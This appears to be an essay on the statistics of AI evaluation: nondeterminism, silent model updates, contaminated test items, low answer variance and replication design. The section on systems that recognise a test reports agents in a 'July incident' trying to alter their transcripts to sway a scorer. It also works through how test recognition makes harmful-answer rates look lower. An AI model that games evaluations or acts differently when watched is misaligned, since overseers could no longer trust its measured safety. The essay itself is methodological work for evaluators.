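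Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical results, so the system seems to follow one of a few arithmetic paths, and this variation does not behave like random noise. Ten repeats under steady load may all take the same path and give the same answer, while ten repeats the next morning all give a different one, so the attempts are clustered by server conditions. Fixing the random seed does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the sampling of tokens.

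A different token does not always change whether an answer is correct. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Still, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Evaluators who control the hardware can measure the effect on scores directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) repeats each evaluation under 12 runtime configurations and reports the standard deviation of accuracy. Evaluators who don't control the hardware can spread repeats over different times of day and alternate between the systems they compare.

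### Silent version changes

A human participant who returns after three months is the same person, but an AI system retested under the same name may be a different network, because providers can update it without notice. Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's results on several tasks between March and June 2023. Hua and colleagues tested four dated releases of GPT-3.5 and found significantly different patterns of career interests in all four.

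If the evaluator tests A in March and B in June, an update between those dates that raises scores by three points adds three points to B's lead. No random effect can remove this, because all of A's scores come from before the update and all of B's from after it. Alternating A and B throughout the study helps if the update affects both, but if only one changes, its score averages two versions. The evaluator should request a dated version where the provider offers one and record the date of every call. Rerunning a fixed set of items at intervals can reveal an unannounced change, as it can with LLM judges.

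### Items the system has seen in training

Usually only a few human participants, if any, have seen a test question before, and each remembers it differently. If an AI system's training data contained the question, every session with that system starts with the same exposure. Lin describes a test of reasoning about false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Memorised examples could explain the drop, as could a shallow reading of the question.

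When a system has seen some items in training, those items and the new ones are no longer *exchangeable*, meaning that the analyst cannot treat them as draws from one distribution. Suppose systems A and B both answer 60% of unfamiliar items correctly, but A has seen 40 of the 400 items in training and gets 95% of those right. A then scores 63.5% and B scores 60%. The statistical model assumes that the system×item deviations average zero, but the deviations caused by training all raise A's score. Their average is absorbed into A's fixed effect, so A appears 3.5 points better. Adding more items with the same proportion seen in training makes this false lead more statistically significant.

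Publication dates can help to separate the two kinds of item. If the evaluator knows that 200 items appeared before A's training ended and 200 afterwards, the statistical model can include a fixed effect for item age and an interaction between age and system. The fixed effect is needed because new items may be harder. The interaction measures whether A's advantage over B, a system trained before any of the items appeared, shrinks on the new items. In the example, A's advantage would be seven points on old items and zero on new ones. But with the item-level variance from MMLU-Pro, the minimum detectable change is about 14 points, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence about whether items had leaked. If the claim concerns new problems, it is safer to base the estimate on the new items alone, even though the interval will be wider.

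### Systems that recognise a test

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Psychologists can hide the purpose of an experiment or keep participants from knowing which condition they are in. Lin argues that researchers cannot blind a language model this way, because it processes the whole prompt and infers details that the prompt leaves out. In one of Lin's examples, when researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model responded as if competitors' prices had changed too, and its simulated demand at first rose with price.

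In safety evaluations, a system may infer that it is being tested, so its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use. The agents in the July incident reasoned at length about how the evaluation would score them, and tried to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. How to score such attempts is a separate question, which arose with METR's time horizons.

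Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 4% of real requests but only 1% of requests it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of test requests. The observed rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.6%. With 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 2% and excludes the true rate of 4%. If an update raises recognition to 95%, the observed rate falls to 1.15%, and the new version looks safer although its behaviour towards users hasn't changed.

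Repeated attempts cannot correct a bias that they all share. To estimate how recognizing a test affects a model's responses, the evaluator can present each request in both an artificial setting and a realistic one, such as a replayed user conversation. The statistical model can then include fixed effects for the difference between the two settings and for any change in that difference after an update. A difference of zero is evidence that recognition has little effect only if the realistic setting was convincing.

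### Answers that vary less than people's

Language models often give nearly the same answer every time. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier reports of a "correct-answer effect", in which a large share of answers falls into one category. This distorts *standardised* effects, which divide a difference by the standard deviation of the answers.

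Suppose a change in wording raises the average rating by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, both for people and for a system. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.1, which psychologists consider small. If the system's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same 0.1-point change is a standardised effect of 0.5, which they would call medium.

In experiments on people, the standard deviation consists largely of differences between people. An AI system's standard deviation consists of random variation between attempts, which the evaluator can reduce by lowering the temperature. At temperature zero, the standard deviation on a single item could fall to zero, which could make the standardised effect infinite.

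The same problem affects sample sizes. With independent answers, detecting a standardised effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 answers per condition, and detecting 0.5 takes about 63. If the effect is 0.5 for the system but 0.1 for people, an evaluator who used the system's figure to plan a study of people would recruit far too few. Using effects in the original units, such as rating points or percentage points, avoids this error. In a study of the system itself, 63 answers to one prompt would show only what happens on that prompt. Counting prompts instead of answers avoids mistaking those 63 answers for a large enough sample.

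### Resets, exact repetition and cheap replication

AI systems also allow designs that are impossible with people. A person who has judged a claim will remember it, so psychologists usually show each participant only one version or vary the order. An AI system can answer every item in every condition with no memory of the others, which removes order effects and provides a paired difference for every item. Messing's fully crossed design for LLM judges depended on this.

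Repeated calls also show which prompts have an effect. In the example with 20 prompts, the standard error of each prompt's effect is 8.9 points with 25 calls per version. With 250 calls, it falls to 2.8 points, which is precise enough to identify the claims for which "I am a doctor" makes a difference. A psychologist could estimate such effects by recruiting more people, but could not observe the same person repeatedly in an unchanged state.

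With an open-weight system, the evaluator can also hold the arithmetic constant by using software that makes results independent of batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this software slows runs about twofold. If two runs then differ only in one word of the prompt, any difference in output comes from that word. But a single pair of runs does not show how often the word would matter at normal temperature or in other prompts.

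Low costs also worsen the problem of multiple comparisons, because an evaluator can try 20 wordings in an afternoon. Lin therefore recommends registering the main comparison in advance and disclosing the variants the researcher tried and abandoned.

Evaluators can also check a surprising result more easily because new model outputs are easy to collect, provided that the new study takes a fresh sample of whatever the claim generalises over, such as prompts. If the evaluator reruns the same 20 medical prompts, the new gap will usually fall within six points of the original 12 because the prompts haven't changed. With 20 new prompts of the same kind, the gap could easily differ by 15 points. A replication with 500 new prompts would need only 1,000 calls.
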